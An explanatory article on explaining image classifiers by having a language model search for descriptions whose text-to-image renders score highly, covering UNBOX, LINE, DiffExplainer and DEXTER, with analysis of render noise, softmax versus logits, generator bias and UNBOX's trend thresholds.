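# Explaining an image classifier by searching for descriptions with a language model and a text-to-image model

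## The classifier, the image generator and the search loop

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. ImageNet-1K, the best-known public list, has a thousand classes, including daisies and snorkels. Classifiers learn from labelled photographs without being told which features define each class, so a classifier may learn to recognise snorkels by the water around them. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs won't reveal this, because the water is in those photographs too.

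One way to find out what an image classifier responds to is to search for words that describe it. A language model writes a short description of a scene, and a text-to-image model generates a picture from that description and a random seed. The classifier scores the picture, and the language model uses the score to revise the description. After many rounds, the best-scoring descriptions serve as a plain-language explanation of the classifier. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Catania, the Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich, is the fullest example. LINE, published a month later, applies a close variant to single neurons.

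This kind of explanation is global, meaning that it covers a whole class and needs no photograph to start from. Older tools such as LIME and SHAP explain one prediction about one picture, so an auditor who uses them on a hundred predictions still has to guess what those predictions have in common. That is a better reason to want a global explanation than the one Carnemolla and colleagues give, which is that the older tools need more than class probabilities and so can't be used on closed models. Their claim seems too strong, since LIME in its basic form only alters a picture and observes the outputs.

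### What the classifier returns

For a picture x, the last layer of a classifier with C classes computes one raw number per class, z₁ to z_C. A function called the softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$\phi(x)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Each result lies between 0 and 1, and the results sum to 1. The target class is the output j that the search is meant to explain, and φ(x)_j is its class probability.

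If three classes have raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the second raw number changes, from 1 to −1, the first class rises to 0.84 because each probability is relative to the other classes, although the picture contains no more evidence for the first class than before. The classifier also has no "none of these" option, so even for a picture of something outside the list, the probabilities of the listed classes sum to 1.

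### How much an outsider gets to see

The owner of a classifier decides how much of its output users can see. The most restrictive option is to return only the top label. A search can then check only whether each picture gets the target label, and until one does, there is no way to determine whether a boat came closer than a coffee mug. Returning the top few scores helps only once the target class is among them. The full list of probabilities gives every picture a score for the target class, however small, and UNBOX assumes this level of access.

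Some outsiders can see more than the classifier's outputs. They may be able to read its activations, which are the numbers that units in the hidden layers produce for a picture, or they may have its weights. With the weights, they can compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change an input to raise a chosen output. Access to outputs alone is usually called black-box, access to some internal quantities such as activations is called gray-box, and access to weights and gradients is called white-box. Definitions vary between papers. Carnemolla and colleagues call a method gray-box if it needs the weights but no images, and white-box if it needs both.

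They motivate the black-box setting with commercial services that they say expose only output probabilities. The documentation of two such services describes more complicated outputs. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon's Rekognition service returns the name of each label it detects, a confidence, and the broader labels above it in a hierarchy. By default it drops labels below 55% confidence, though the caller can change that threshold, and it returns at most 1,000 labels. Unlike softmax outputs, the confidences don't have to sum to 100%. In an example on an older AWS reference page, *detect_labels*, a picture of a tulip gets "flower", "plant" and "tulip" at 99.0562 each, which adds up to nearly 300%.

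Google's Cloud Vision service also gives names. Its label detection returns a list of annotation objects, according to Google Cloud's documentation. An older Google Cloud client reference, *google.cloud.vision.v1.image_annotator_pb2*, specifies that each object holds a textual description, an opaque identifier and a score from 0 to 1.

A real auditor would be given the class name, whereas UNBOX has to work towards it from an unnamed output. The auditor could therefore go straight to testing which cues make the name appear. But the auditor may be worse off in another respect, because a search that starts far from its target depends on small changes in probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a useful hint under full access, but a 55% threshold hides it. Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on two standard architectures, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, with full probabilities, so we don't yet know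 how well the loop would work against a service like Rekognition.

### The search problem

Activation maximization is the search for an input that makes a chosen output or neuron respond as strongly as possible. Researchers first looked for such inputs in large image collections, as Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, recount. This was expensive, and a collection may simply not contain the telling picture. The alternative was to make one: start from a random image, compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the pixels, change the pixels a little in that direction, and repeat. In symbols,

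$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \left[\phi_j(x) - R(x)\right]$$

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural pictures. Without the penalty the procedure tends to find "fooling" images, which excite the neuron strongly and look like nothing at all. A later refinement put an image generator in front of the classifier, so that the search could only reach pictures the generator was able to make. Those early generators knew only the kind of pictures in their own training data, however, which limited the biases a search could turn up.

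A text-to-image model G loosens that limit, and it also moves the search from pixels to language. The problem becomes

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}\left[\phi\big(G(p, \text{seed})\big)_j\right]$$

with p ranging over short texts. In words: find the description whose pictures, averaged over random seeds, get the highest probability for the target class. The penalty R has gone, because G already tends to draw plausible pictures. One picture drawn from a description is a render, and what the description earns from its renders is its score.

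Averaging the score over seeds matters because a description can only count as the explanation if the score comes from its words rather than from a lucky image. Pennisi and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned on one fixed seed overfits to it and no longer yields varied images when the seed changes, so they draw a new seed at every step.

The search is useful because its solution need not contain the name of the class. For one ImageNet classifier, the images that DiffExplainer found for "padlock" showed a pattern of wood but no padlock.

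### Searching with gradients

DiffExplainer solves a version of this problem with full access to the classifier. A text-to-image model converts each word of its prompt into a vector before generating an image. DiffExplainer replaces one or more of these word vectors with free vectors, then adjusts them by gradient descent, passing the gradient from the classifier back through the whole image generation process. The user can fix other parts of the prompt. For example, putting "the shape of" in front directs the search toward shapes that activate the target. The weakness is that the free vectors need not correspond to any word, so the prompt is usually unreadable even though the images are readable.

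DEXTER, a method that Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes the prompt readable. It starts from "a picture of a" followed by blanks, and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to choose the missing words. The only adjustable part is a set of vectors placed before the sentence, which steer BERT's choices. Picking a word is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block a gradient, so DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, which gives the choice a form that gradients can pass through.

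The gradient reaching the steering vectors was still too weak, and the search often stalled. Carnemolla and colleagues fixed this in DEXTER with a second objective, which rewards BERT for predicting the words that have scored best so far. They averaged each word's past scores so that a single lucky picture couldn't promote it. They then generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how often the classifier recognised the target. With prompts of several words, it did so in about 12% of images without the second objective and 75% with it, compared with 65% for the plain class name. On the 15 classes known for misleading cues, the rate was 63% with DEXTER's words and 43% with the class name. These figures are averages, and results varied a great deal from class to class.

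Neither method works on a closed model. The gradient has to travel back through the classifier, and for that one needs its weights.

### Searching with scores or criticism alone

A second line of work, unrelated to explaining classifiers, studied whether a language model could improve a text when its only feedback is a score. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, short for "optimization by prompting". The language model receives a description of the task and a list of earlier attempts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and proposes several new attempts. A program scores these and adds them to the list. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of how well small language models perform in this role, shows a typical list of opening phrases for answers to maths problems, in which "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores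 72.

Some of the best prompts the method found were odd. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" brought one model to 80.2% accuracy, against 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues also found that the method worked less well on larger route-finding problems. When asked for the shortest route through 10 points, all three language models they tested found it in every trial. With 50 points, the best model's routes were 11% longer than the optimum on average, and the other two models' routes were more than twice as long as necessary. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures matter less now than the general pattern that reading a list of scores works well when the space of options is small.

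Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, used written criticism in place of a list. Suppose a prompt leads a language model to an answer, and a second call evaluates the answer. TextGrad asks a language model how the answer should change in view of the evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. A final call rewrites the prompt. The criticism passes backwards through the steps much as a gradient passes back through a network, and *TextGrad* calls it a "textual gradient", while making clear that this is a metaphor. The advice is not guaranteed to improve the result. TextGrad also has the advantage that its critic usually has text to work from, such as a failed software test. A classifier returns only a probability, which UNBOX has to turn into a sentence before a critic can use it.

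*LLMs can see and hear without any training* (Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of search to images with MILS, a method for captioning and several other tasks. A language model proposes candidate texts, a second model scores them, and the language model uses the scores to propose new ones. For captions, the scorer is similar to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?* (2025) criticises MILS for its heavy computing needs, and reports that it starts with roughly 30,000 candidate captions per image and feeds back the top 50 or so. Ashutosh and colleagues also used MILS to rewrite prompts for text-to-image models. *No Concept Left Behind* (2025) similarly uses a language model to rewrite a prompt, a text-to-image model to generate an image from it, and a variant of CLIP to score the image, both as a whole and concept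 by concept.

By late 2025, all the parts of the loop had already been combined. In *No Concept Left Behind*, the scorer is trusted and the aim is a better picture. In March 2026, UNBOX replaced the scorer with an unknown classifier, with the aim of learning about that classifier. The paper takes the idea of language-based feedback from TextGrad and its goal from DiffExplainer and DEXTER. Five of its authors had also worked on DEXTER.

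### One turn of the loop

Suppose an auditor wants to know what output number 7 of a classifier responds to, but has no name for that output. This example follows the steps of UNBOX, with invented pictures and numbers. The previous turn's description, "a mug on a table", scored 0.0001. The current description is "a dog on a beach".

The text-to-image model draws the current description, and the image shows a spaniel on sand. The classifier returns its full list of probabilities, but the program reads only the seventh, which is 0.002. The program compares this with the earlier scores and writes a sentence saying roughly that confidence has improved but is still very low. A language model receives that sentence, the current description, a record of recent attempts and the best results so far. It writes advice to keep the dog but change the surroundings completely. A second call to the language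 model applies the advice and returns "a dog running through snow", which the text-to-image model draws in the next turn.

The language model never receives the picture. If the text-to-image model had drawn the spaniel in a garden and the score had been the same, the language model would still have written its advice for a beach.

Some turns later, "huskies pulling a sled" might score 0.9, and the auditor would reasonably guess that output 7 stands for dog sleds. If "a snowy forest trail" then scored just as high with no dog or sled in the generated image, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the snow.

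## Scoring a description by drawing it

The language model never sees the pictures, so it revises its descriptions based only on the scores. UNBOX and LINE differ in how many pictures they draw for each score and in which number they take from the network.

### From text to number in UNBOX and LINE

A diffusion model starts from random noise, determined by a seed, and removes the noise in steps until a picture that fits the text remains. More steps usually give a cleaner picture but take longer. Carnemolla and colleagues use FLUX.1-schnell, a model built for speed, and run it for a single step. UNBOX draws one picture per description and uses the classifier's probability for the target class as the score. It also tests single words from its better descriptions, again with one picture each.

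LINE explains neurons inside a network, so it needs to read their activations. For each candidate concept, a phrase of one to three words, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, draw five pictures with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open text-to-image model from 2023. The program puts the concept into a fixed sentence that asks for a realistic photo, then adds a camera angle and a kind of lighting at random. There are four angles (extreme close-up, wide angle, aerial and low) and three kinds of lighting (cinematic, sunlight and studio), which makes twelve combinations. The score of a concept t is the mean activation of neuron n over the five pictures:

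$$s(t) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_n(x_i)$$

Varying the angles and lighting keeps a concept from scoring high just because it suits one kind of shot. But five pictures can't cover all twelve combinations, so two concepts will usually get different mixes, and some of the difference between their scores may come from the camera angles. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the angle and lighting often overshadowed very abstract concepts, such as "weighted axis".

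LINE fixes its seeds so that a given concept always produces the same five pictures. In a published trace for a neuron that LINE ends up labelling "weightlifting", the language model proposes "dumbbell" at the eighth step, although that concept was already on the starting list. "Dumbbell" gets 0.72 both times because LINE scores the same five pictures twice. The matching scores therefore don't show that the measurement is precise, and five new pictures might have scored quite differently.

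### How far a few renders can mislead

Suppose that 30% of a description's renders score 0.90 and the other 70% score 0.01, perhaps because the text-to-image model includes the decisive object only some of the time. The description's true score is the mean:

$$0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.277$$

If the search draws only one picture, the description has a 30% chance of scoring 0.90 and looking excellent, and a 70% chance of scoring 0.01 and looking useless. Neither score is close to the mean of 0.277. The standard deviation of a single render's score is 0.89 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.41, and the standard error of a mean over n renders is that figure divided by √n. Five renders reduce the standard error to about 0.18, but there is still a 17% chance that all five come out badly and the description scores 0.01.

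How much this noise matters in practice depends on how often it puts two descriptions in the wrong order. A steady description whose renders all score 0.50 is clearly better on average than the erratic one.

| Renders per description | Standard error of the erratic description | Chance that it outscores the steady one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.08 | under 1% |

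Halving the error in a description's score takes four times as many renders. A search that keeps the highest-scoring descriptions will also tend to keep some that scored high by chance.

Drawing one picture per description is a reasonable choice for part of the search. Early on, when one description may score 0.0001 and another 0.1, a single render of each is often enough to tell them apart. It also leaves time to try five times as many descriptions. The noise does more harm later, when the search is choosing between several good descriptions, and in classes where the wording hardly affects the score. Carnemolla and colleagues give the howler monkey as an example of the second problem. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys contain dense foliage, with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Rewording the description changed the probability only slightly, and the search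 oscillated without settling. More renders per description might have helped, but we don't know, because the published ablation of UNBOX varies only its memory and its intensity signal.

The choice of seed also matters. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that a classifier can identify, with over 99.9% accuracy, which seed produced a picture. It also reports that some seeds consistently produce greyscale pictures, large areas of sky or visible borders, and that the seed affects where an object appears and how large it is. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) finds that some seeds are clearly better than others for getting the number and position of objects right. If the target class were "kite", a seed that tends to produce sky might raise the score of almost any outdoor description.

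Using the same seeds for every description would partly cancel such effects when the search compares two scores. The risk is that the search finds words that work only with those seeds, a problem Pennisi and colleagues warned about with DiffExplainer. It probably makes sense to reuse seeds while comparing candidates, then score the winner again with new seeds before trusting it.

### Why LINE averages activations

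Before LINE, researchers who compared neuron descriptions often used a different kind of score. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced a benchmark that draws 50 pictures from a description and compares the neuron's activations with those for a control set of real photographs. One of its two measures is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If A₀ holds the activations for the control photographs and A₁ those for the generated pictures, then

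$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

The AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control photograph. A random description would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more than every photograph. The other measure, the mean activation difference (MAD), subtracts the mean activation for the controls from the mean activation for the generated pictures, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations.

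Zaigrajew and colleagues use the plain mean during the search because AUC and MAD both need a control set and the AUC often saturates. Saturation is the more serious problem. Once the pictures of a concept activate the neuron more strongly than nearly all the photographs do, the AUC can't rise much further, even if the next concept activates it far more strongly. For neuron 1703 of a ResNet50, three labelling methods produced "terrapin", "python" and "turtle", all with an AUC of 0.99. Those scores would give a language model no basis for choosing between turtles and snakes. The mean activation distinguishes them better, since "terrapin" scored 2.85 and "snake" 2.15 in LINE's own search.

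The case against MAD is weaker. For any one neuron, the control photographs stay the same, so MAD subtracts one constant from the mean and divides by another, which ranks concepts exactly as the mean does. The control set would also add little work, since LINE already runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network to choose its first concepts.

Activations have no common scale, so a mean such as the 1.46 for "weightlifting" is hard to interpret without knowing the neuron's usual activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore include in their figures the activation that only 1% of real photographs exceed. For neuron 1703 that value is 2.46, so the "terrapin" pictures activated it more strongly, on average, than 99% of photographs did. A mean is also easier to distort than an AUC, because one outlier among five pictures can raise it a lot.

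### What a probability hides

Using only probabilities in the search has another drawback: the target's probability can rise just because a rival's raw number, or logit, has fallen, as in the earlier example with three classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit when they generated pictures of what a classifier had learned. When they tried maximising the probability instead, the pictures were less distinct. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also maximised the logit, noting that a class with a modest logit can have a high probability if the other logits are small.

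An outsider can't solve this problem by collecting the probabilities of all the classes. In the three-class example, the logits went from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, −1 and 0. If they had gone to 4, 1 and 2 instead, the picture would have contained much more evidence for the first class, but all three probabilities would have been the same as for 2, −1 and 0. Each logit in one set is 2 higher than in the other, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

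Probabilities also compress differences at both ends of the scale. It is easier to see how much with the log-odds, which anyone can compute from the probability p of the target class j:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_j - \log\sum_{k \neq j} e^{z_k}$$

The right-hand side is the target's logit minus a combined figure for the other classes. Rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, from 0.50 to 0.91, and from 0.99 to 0.999 each add about 2.3 to the log-odds. A search that looked only at differences in probability would rank the second rise far above the other two and could easily miss them.

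The choice of scale can change which description ranks higher. The erratic description from the earlier example has a mean probability of 0.277, so it ranks above a steady description that always scores 0.20. If the search averages log-odds instead, the steady description ranks higher, with a mean of about −1.4 against about −2.6. The mean probability is the better measure for finding words that often produce a confident classification, while the mean log-odds better reflects the typical picture.

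A probability's dependence on rival classes is sometimes useful, though. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes a picture of an elephant that a classifier rated most likely to be one of three kinds of elephant. The evidence behind the three logits looked much alike, because all elephants have similar features, but the evidence behind the probabilities showed that the classifier used the ears to tell the three apart. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduced a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that matter to a class, gives a similar example with a picture of a dog and a cat. With "cat" as the target, the method highlighted both animals when it used logits and mainly the cat when it used probabilities.

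An auditor who wants to know why a classifier chooses one label over another should use the probability, which is also what the classifier's user sees. The logit is better for finding out what counts as evidence for a class on its own. UNBOX can address only the first question, so its descriptions are best read as explaining what separates the target class from the others on the list.

### The generator as part of the instrument

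Every score also depends on the text-to-image model. There is some evidence that generated pictures of ordinary objects are a fair substitute for photographs. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 50 classes and compared how strongly these pictures and real photographs activated the matching output neurons in four ImageNet classifiers. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Correct class names got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones got between 0.44 and 0.49.

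Those results come from SDXL and a detailed prompt that Kopf and colleagues picked because its pictures most resembled photographs. They may not hold for single-step pictures from FLUX.1-schnell. Kopf and colleagues also found that the best wording depends on the subject. Asking for a close-up works well for objects, and a plain "photo of" works well for scenes.

Sometimes the model fails to draw what the text asks for. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) examined 1,000 pictures sampled from 12 text-to-image models and found that the requested object was missing from 92 of them. A failure rate near 9% would matter a good deal to a search that draws only one picture, because a good description would then be scored on a picture of something else. Averaging over several pictures helps if the failures are occasional, but not if the model can hardly ever draw the phrase. Kopf and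 colleagues suspect that this is much of the reason why MILAN, an older labelling method that produces phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", had an average AUC below 0.65. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble in medical and satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist.

A short description leaves most of a picture open, and the generator tends to fill the gaps in the same way each time. This is a subtler problem, because the pictures look fine. Rassin and colleagues measured this tendency by asking for common objects without specifying details such as shape or colour, then using a vision-language model to record which details appeared. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. Their score runs from 0, where every picture has the same detail, to 1, where all the options appear equally often. None of the 12 models exceeded 0.64. SDXL, which LINE uses, scored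 0.59, and FLUX.1-schnell scored 0.48 with the standard settings of a common software library.

Drawing more pictures can't correct for this. Suppose a classifier responds to any brown disc. The description "a cookie" would score well however many pictures were drawn, and the scores wouldn't show that the shape mattered more than the food. The search would have to try "a square cookie" to find out. The same problem applies to backgrounds that the generator adds but the description didn't mention.

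### Changing the generator

To test how much the generator matters, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with three generators on 100 random neurons from a ResNet50 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Besides SDXL, they used the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which is related to the model in UNBOX. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to produce plain photographs, SDXL's images were more stylised, and FLUX.1-dev's looked the most like film stills.

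They then compared the highest activation that LINE reached for each neuron. FLUX.1-dev did slightly better than SDXL, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). SDXL did better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 (p = 0.04), which is fairly weak evidence given that they ran two tests. They kept SDXL because it needs less memory and runs faster.

This shows that LINE can find strongly activating pictures with either of the newer generators. Two searches could still reach equal activations with quite different descriptions, and the descriptions matter more than the activations for an explanation.

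Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked whether LINE's results on the CoSy benchmark depended on both using the same image generator, SDXL. LINE might have been finding words whose pictures excite the neuron particularly when SDXL draws them. They ran LINE with FLUX.1-dev on six combinations of network and training data, and kept SDXL for the benchmark. The table gives averages over all six. Its last column shows the best result from three competing methods on each measure.

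| Measure | LINE with SDXL | LINE with FLUX.1-dev | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| Correlation on real photographs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

Changing the generator reduced LINE's lead in AUC by about a fifth and its lead in MAD by nearly a third. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that LINE still outperforms its competitors, which is true of the averages and of the AUC in all six cases. The one exception on MAD is a ResNet18 trained on Places365, where LINE with FLUX.1-dev scored 3.51 and the best competitor scored 3.63.

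The drop could be because the benchmark favours words found with its own generator, or because FLUX.1-dev is worse at this job. One could separate these explanations by redrawing the benchmark's pictures with FLUX.1-dev and seeing whether the order reverses. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead used a test without generated pictures, shown in the last row of the table. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the neuron's label fits each real photograph, and the test checks whether those ratings rise and fall with the neuron's activation. The two versions of LINE scored almost equally, so the researchers conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the evaluation uses a matching one.

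That conclusion seems too strong. All the correlations in the last row are tiny. When Zaigrajew and colleagues skipped the search and kept the best label from LINE's starting list, the correlation was still 0.045. A test that barely separates a full search from no search is unlikely to detect a difference between two generators. The individual results also vary more than the average suggests. Among the classifiers trained on ImageNet, the correlation for ResNet50 was 0.081 with SDXL and 0.065 with FLUX.1-dev, while for ResNet18 it was 0.057 and 0.066, respectively.

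UNBOX has no comparable experiment, though it has a greater need for one because it relies on single pictures from one of the less varied generators. One check that would take little compute is to redraw its final descriptions with a second text-to-image model and several new seeds. If a description's score fell sharply, the original result probably depended more on FLUX.1-schnell than on the classifier.

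## Revising one description from the trend of its scores

UNBOX revises one description at a time. The language model doesn't receive the score itself, only a short English phrase based on it. For an ImageNet class whose probability starts close to zero, the phrase keeps almost no information about the score.

### One iteration

The search for an ImageNet class starts from "a picture of a random object". Every iteration then does the following:

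1. The text-to-image model draws the current description once.
2. The classifier returns its probabilities, and the program keeps the one for the target class, s.
3. The program compares s with a moving average of past scores, which gives the trend, and with a fixed threshold, which gives the intensity.
4. It looks up the phrase that belongs to that trend and intensity.
5. If s is at least 0.01, it saves the description and tests its words one by one.
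6. A call to the language model, named the Feedback Agent, takes the description, the phrase and some records of earlier attempts, and returns a critique.
7. Another call, named the Updater Agent, applies the critique and returns the next description.

The loop ends once the classifier has picked the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 iterations. The new description always replaces the old one, even if it scores worse.

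The starting text changes when the auditor knows roughly what the classifier is for. In their tests for bias, Carnemolla and colleagues started from "a picture of a bird" for a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds, and from "a picture of a celebrity" for one trained on celebrity faces.

### From a score to a phrase

The trend at step t is the new score minus the moving average of the earlier ones, and the intensity is the distance still to go to a threshold of 0.01:

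$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\; 0.01 - s_t)$$

The program classifies the trend as "up" if T is above 0.0001, "down" if T is below −0.0001, and "flat" otherwise. This tolerance keeps trivial changes from counting as up or down.

The intensity also becomes a state, which the lookup table labels "micro", "moderate" or "strong" for the size of the edit that the language model should make. When the score is rising, the language model is always told first that confidence has improved, and the rest of the phrase depends on the intensity. For "strong", it is told that confidence is still very low, below 0.001, and is asked for "strong variations in the subject and context of the prompt". For "moderate", it is told that the description is on the right track and contains something useful, but is given the suggestion to change the subject or context. For "micro", it is asked only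 for tiny adjustments in the same direction.

The first step uses a separate phrase, which recommends a single, centred subject on a plain background with even lighting. This is a sensible way to test objects, but an odd starting point if the classifier relies on backgrounds.

The value of 0.001 has a natural meaning for ImageNet, since a classifier that spread its probability evenly over a thousand classes would give each one 0.001. The 0.01 threshold is harder to justify. A description that scores 0.02 has an intensity of zero, the same as one that scores 0.95, so the program presumably prompts for tiny adjustments in both cases. But at a score of 0.02, the classifier gives 98% of its probability to other classes, and tiny adjustments to a picture of a husky may never add a sled.

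For the bias tests, Carnemolla and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9. A classifier with two classes gives at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more for any picture, so a threshold of 0.01 would have been useless there.

### Writing the critique and applying it

Both agents run on gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They differ only in their instructions and in what the program gives them.

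In its instructions, the Feedback Agent is a "backward-pass agent", a term that follows TextGrad's comparison of criticism to gradients. The "loss" in these instructions is high when the class probability is low. The agent must suggest variations that would raise the probability. If the loss is very high, getting worse, or unchanged for at least three steps, the agent should give up on the current idea and explore by switching the scenario, subject, setting or action and trying "different concrete domains".

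The Updater Agent gets the current description and the critique. It must make the suggested edits, keep the subject unless the critique names a new one, and return only the new description, in at most 20 words. If the critique asks to leave something out, such as text or logos, the agent adds a short clause to the description that excludes it.

The word limit matters for the explanation as well as the picture. Without it, the language model could keep adding details, and if a 60-word scene scored highly, an auditor would have little idea which detail caused the high score.

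Neither agent sees the pictures, but an earlier method with a similar loop used them. In *Domain Bridge*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024) tried to work out what an unknown classifier recognises, using only the top label it returns for each picture. They generated several pictures from each description and measured the share that received the target label. A captioning tool then described the pictures that received it, and those captions became the next descriptions to test. If the text-to-image model had put a fence behind a dog and the classifier was responding to the fence, the caption could mention it.

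### Two memories

Carnemolla and colleagues found that with the phrase alone, the language model dropped promising details, overwrote useful changes, and sometimes went back and forth between the same ideas. They added two records to prevent this.

The long-term record, called the Global Optimization Context, holds every description that scored at least 0.01 and the five best lexical units found so far. A lexical unit is a single meaningful word from one of those descriptions. To find these units, the program splits a description into words, discards words such as "the" and "through", draws a picture from each remaining word alone, and records the class probability.

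Their example is ImageNet's dog sled class. Huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing may each activate it. A search that only edits its latest description might settle on huskies and lose the other cues, whereas the list can keep several available for the Feedback Agent to use later.

But testing words individually also has drawbacks. "People in winter clothing" is split into "people", "winter" and "clothing". A picture generated from "clothing" may show shirts on a rack, so a cue that needs all three words could be left off the list even if the classifier responds to it strongly. The list also has a maximum length but apparently no minimum score, so if a class has only two good words, three weak ones can fill the remaining places.

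The short-term record, or Local Optimization Context, holds the last ten descriptions and the Feedback Agent's critique of each. It is meant to stop the language model from returning to something it has just rejected, and to show which changes have been helping. It seems better suited to the first purpose, because the pairs contain no scores and the language model has to infer from its own earlier critiques whether a change worked.

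### A search that starts near zero

Suppose the target is the dog sled class, and the search begins with a picture that the classifier finds nothing like one. The table follows six steps with invented descriptions and scores. It uses a simple moving average in which each new score counts for half:

$$\bar{s}_t = 0.5\,\bar{s}_{t-1} + 0.5\,s_t$$

The constant of 0.5 is only for illustration. The average in each row covers the steps before it.

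| Step | Description | Score | Average so far | Trend | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a picture of a random object | 0.000002 | none | none | first step |
| 2 | a wooden chair | 0.000008 | 0.000002 | 0.000006 | flat |
| 3 | a bicycle by a fence | 0.00003 | 0.000005 | 0.000025 | flat |
| 4 | a bicycle in snow | 0.00009 | 0.0000175 | 0.0000725 | flat |
| 5 | a skier on a snowy trail | 0.0004 | 0.000054 | 0.00035 | up |
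| 6 | dogs running through snow | 0.012 | 0.00023 | 0.012 | up |

By step 3 the score has risen fifteenfold, from 0.000002 to 0.00003, but the program still reports it as flat. At step 4 the snow triples the score, which is a clue the search needs, but the program reports it as flat again. After three flat results in a row, the language model is instructed to switch to something else. Here it changes the bicycle and keeps the snow, but it could just as easily have kept the bicycle and replaced the snow with a beach.

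This is true for any smoothing constant. If every score so far is below 0.0001, any average of them is also between 0 and 0.0001, so the difference between two such numbers can't exceed the tolerance. A fall from 0.00009 to 0.000001 would also count as flat.

The intensity doesn't help either. It moves from 0.009998 at step 1 to 0.00991 at step 4, which makes no difference to the phrase.

Scores this low are probably common. When the classifier assigns a 95% probability to "bicycle", the other 999 classes share the remaining 5%, an average of about 0.00005 each, which is half the tolerance. The probability is rarely spread evenly. A class that looks a bit like a bicycle will get much more than the average, which leaves even less for the others.

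### Guessing until something registers

When scores are below 0.0001, the search depends on the language model's guesses. The model can use the fact that the last description didn't work, along with a record of the last ten. The long-term record should still be empty, since no description has reached 0.01.

The language model may still get some of the information missing from the trend through the "best prompt". The Feedback Agent's instructions list this among its inputs and define it as the highest-confidence description so far, without mentioning a threshold. If the program supplies it from the first step, the language model could infer that the snow had helped when "a bicycle in snow" replaced "a bicycle by a fence" as the best description. But the written definition of the long-term record admits only descriptions that score 0.01 or more, and under that rule there would be no best description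 to show.

Guessing may still work. A language model can name many kinds of object, UNBOX allows 1,000 steps, and a guess only has to be close enough to the class to raise the probability noticeably. If the class is dog sled, dogs or snow might be enough at first. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the final words often match the class, so the search must often get out of the near-zero region somehow.

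The guesses will still have a pattern, because a language model asked for different concrete domains will probably try dogs, cars and kitchens well before horizontal bars. The short-term record covers only ten steps, so in a blind phase of 200 steps the language model could try the same kitchen several times. In LINE, by contrast, Zaigrajew and colleagues give the language model a scoreboard that keeps tested concepts with their actual scores, so a small gain remains visible.

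A search can also begin with many descriptions at once. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, Zhang and colleagues tried starting from the 1,000 ImageNet class names and from the single word "place". If an early description produced no picture with the target label, GPT-4 added details such as subclasses, colours or poses until a description produced one.

Both starting points led to the same results, and the method identified 360 of the 365 classes, according to the researchers' own manual matching. The search took at most two rounds from "place" and up to eight from the ImageNet names. Telling the language model that the classifier recognises places therefore shortened the search more than giving it a thousand specific but mostly irrelevant suggestions. An auditor who runs UNBOX on a commercial classifier will usually know what kind of thing it recognises, so starting from a random object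 would waste rounds.

### Log-probability as a remedy

The obvious fix is to compute the trend from the natural logarithm of the score, which, like the log-odds, keeps small rises visible. In the example above, the trend in logarithms would be 1.4 at step 2, then 2.0, 2.1, 2.5 and 4.7. With a tolerance of 0.69, which treats any doubling as a real change, all five steps would be "up".

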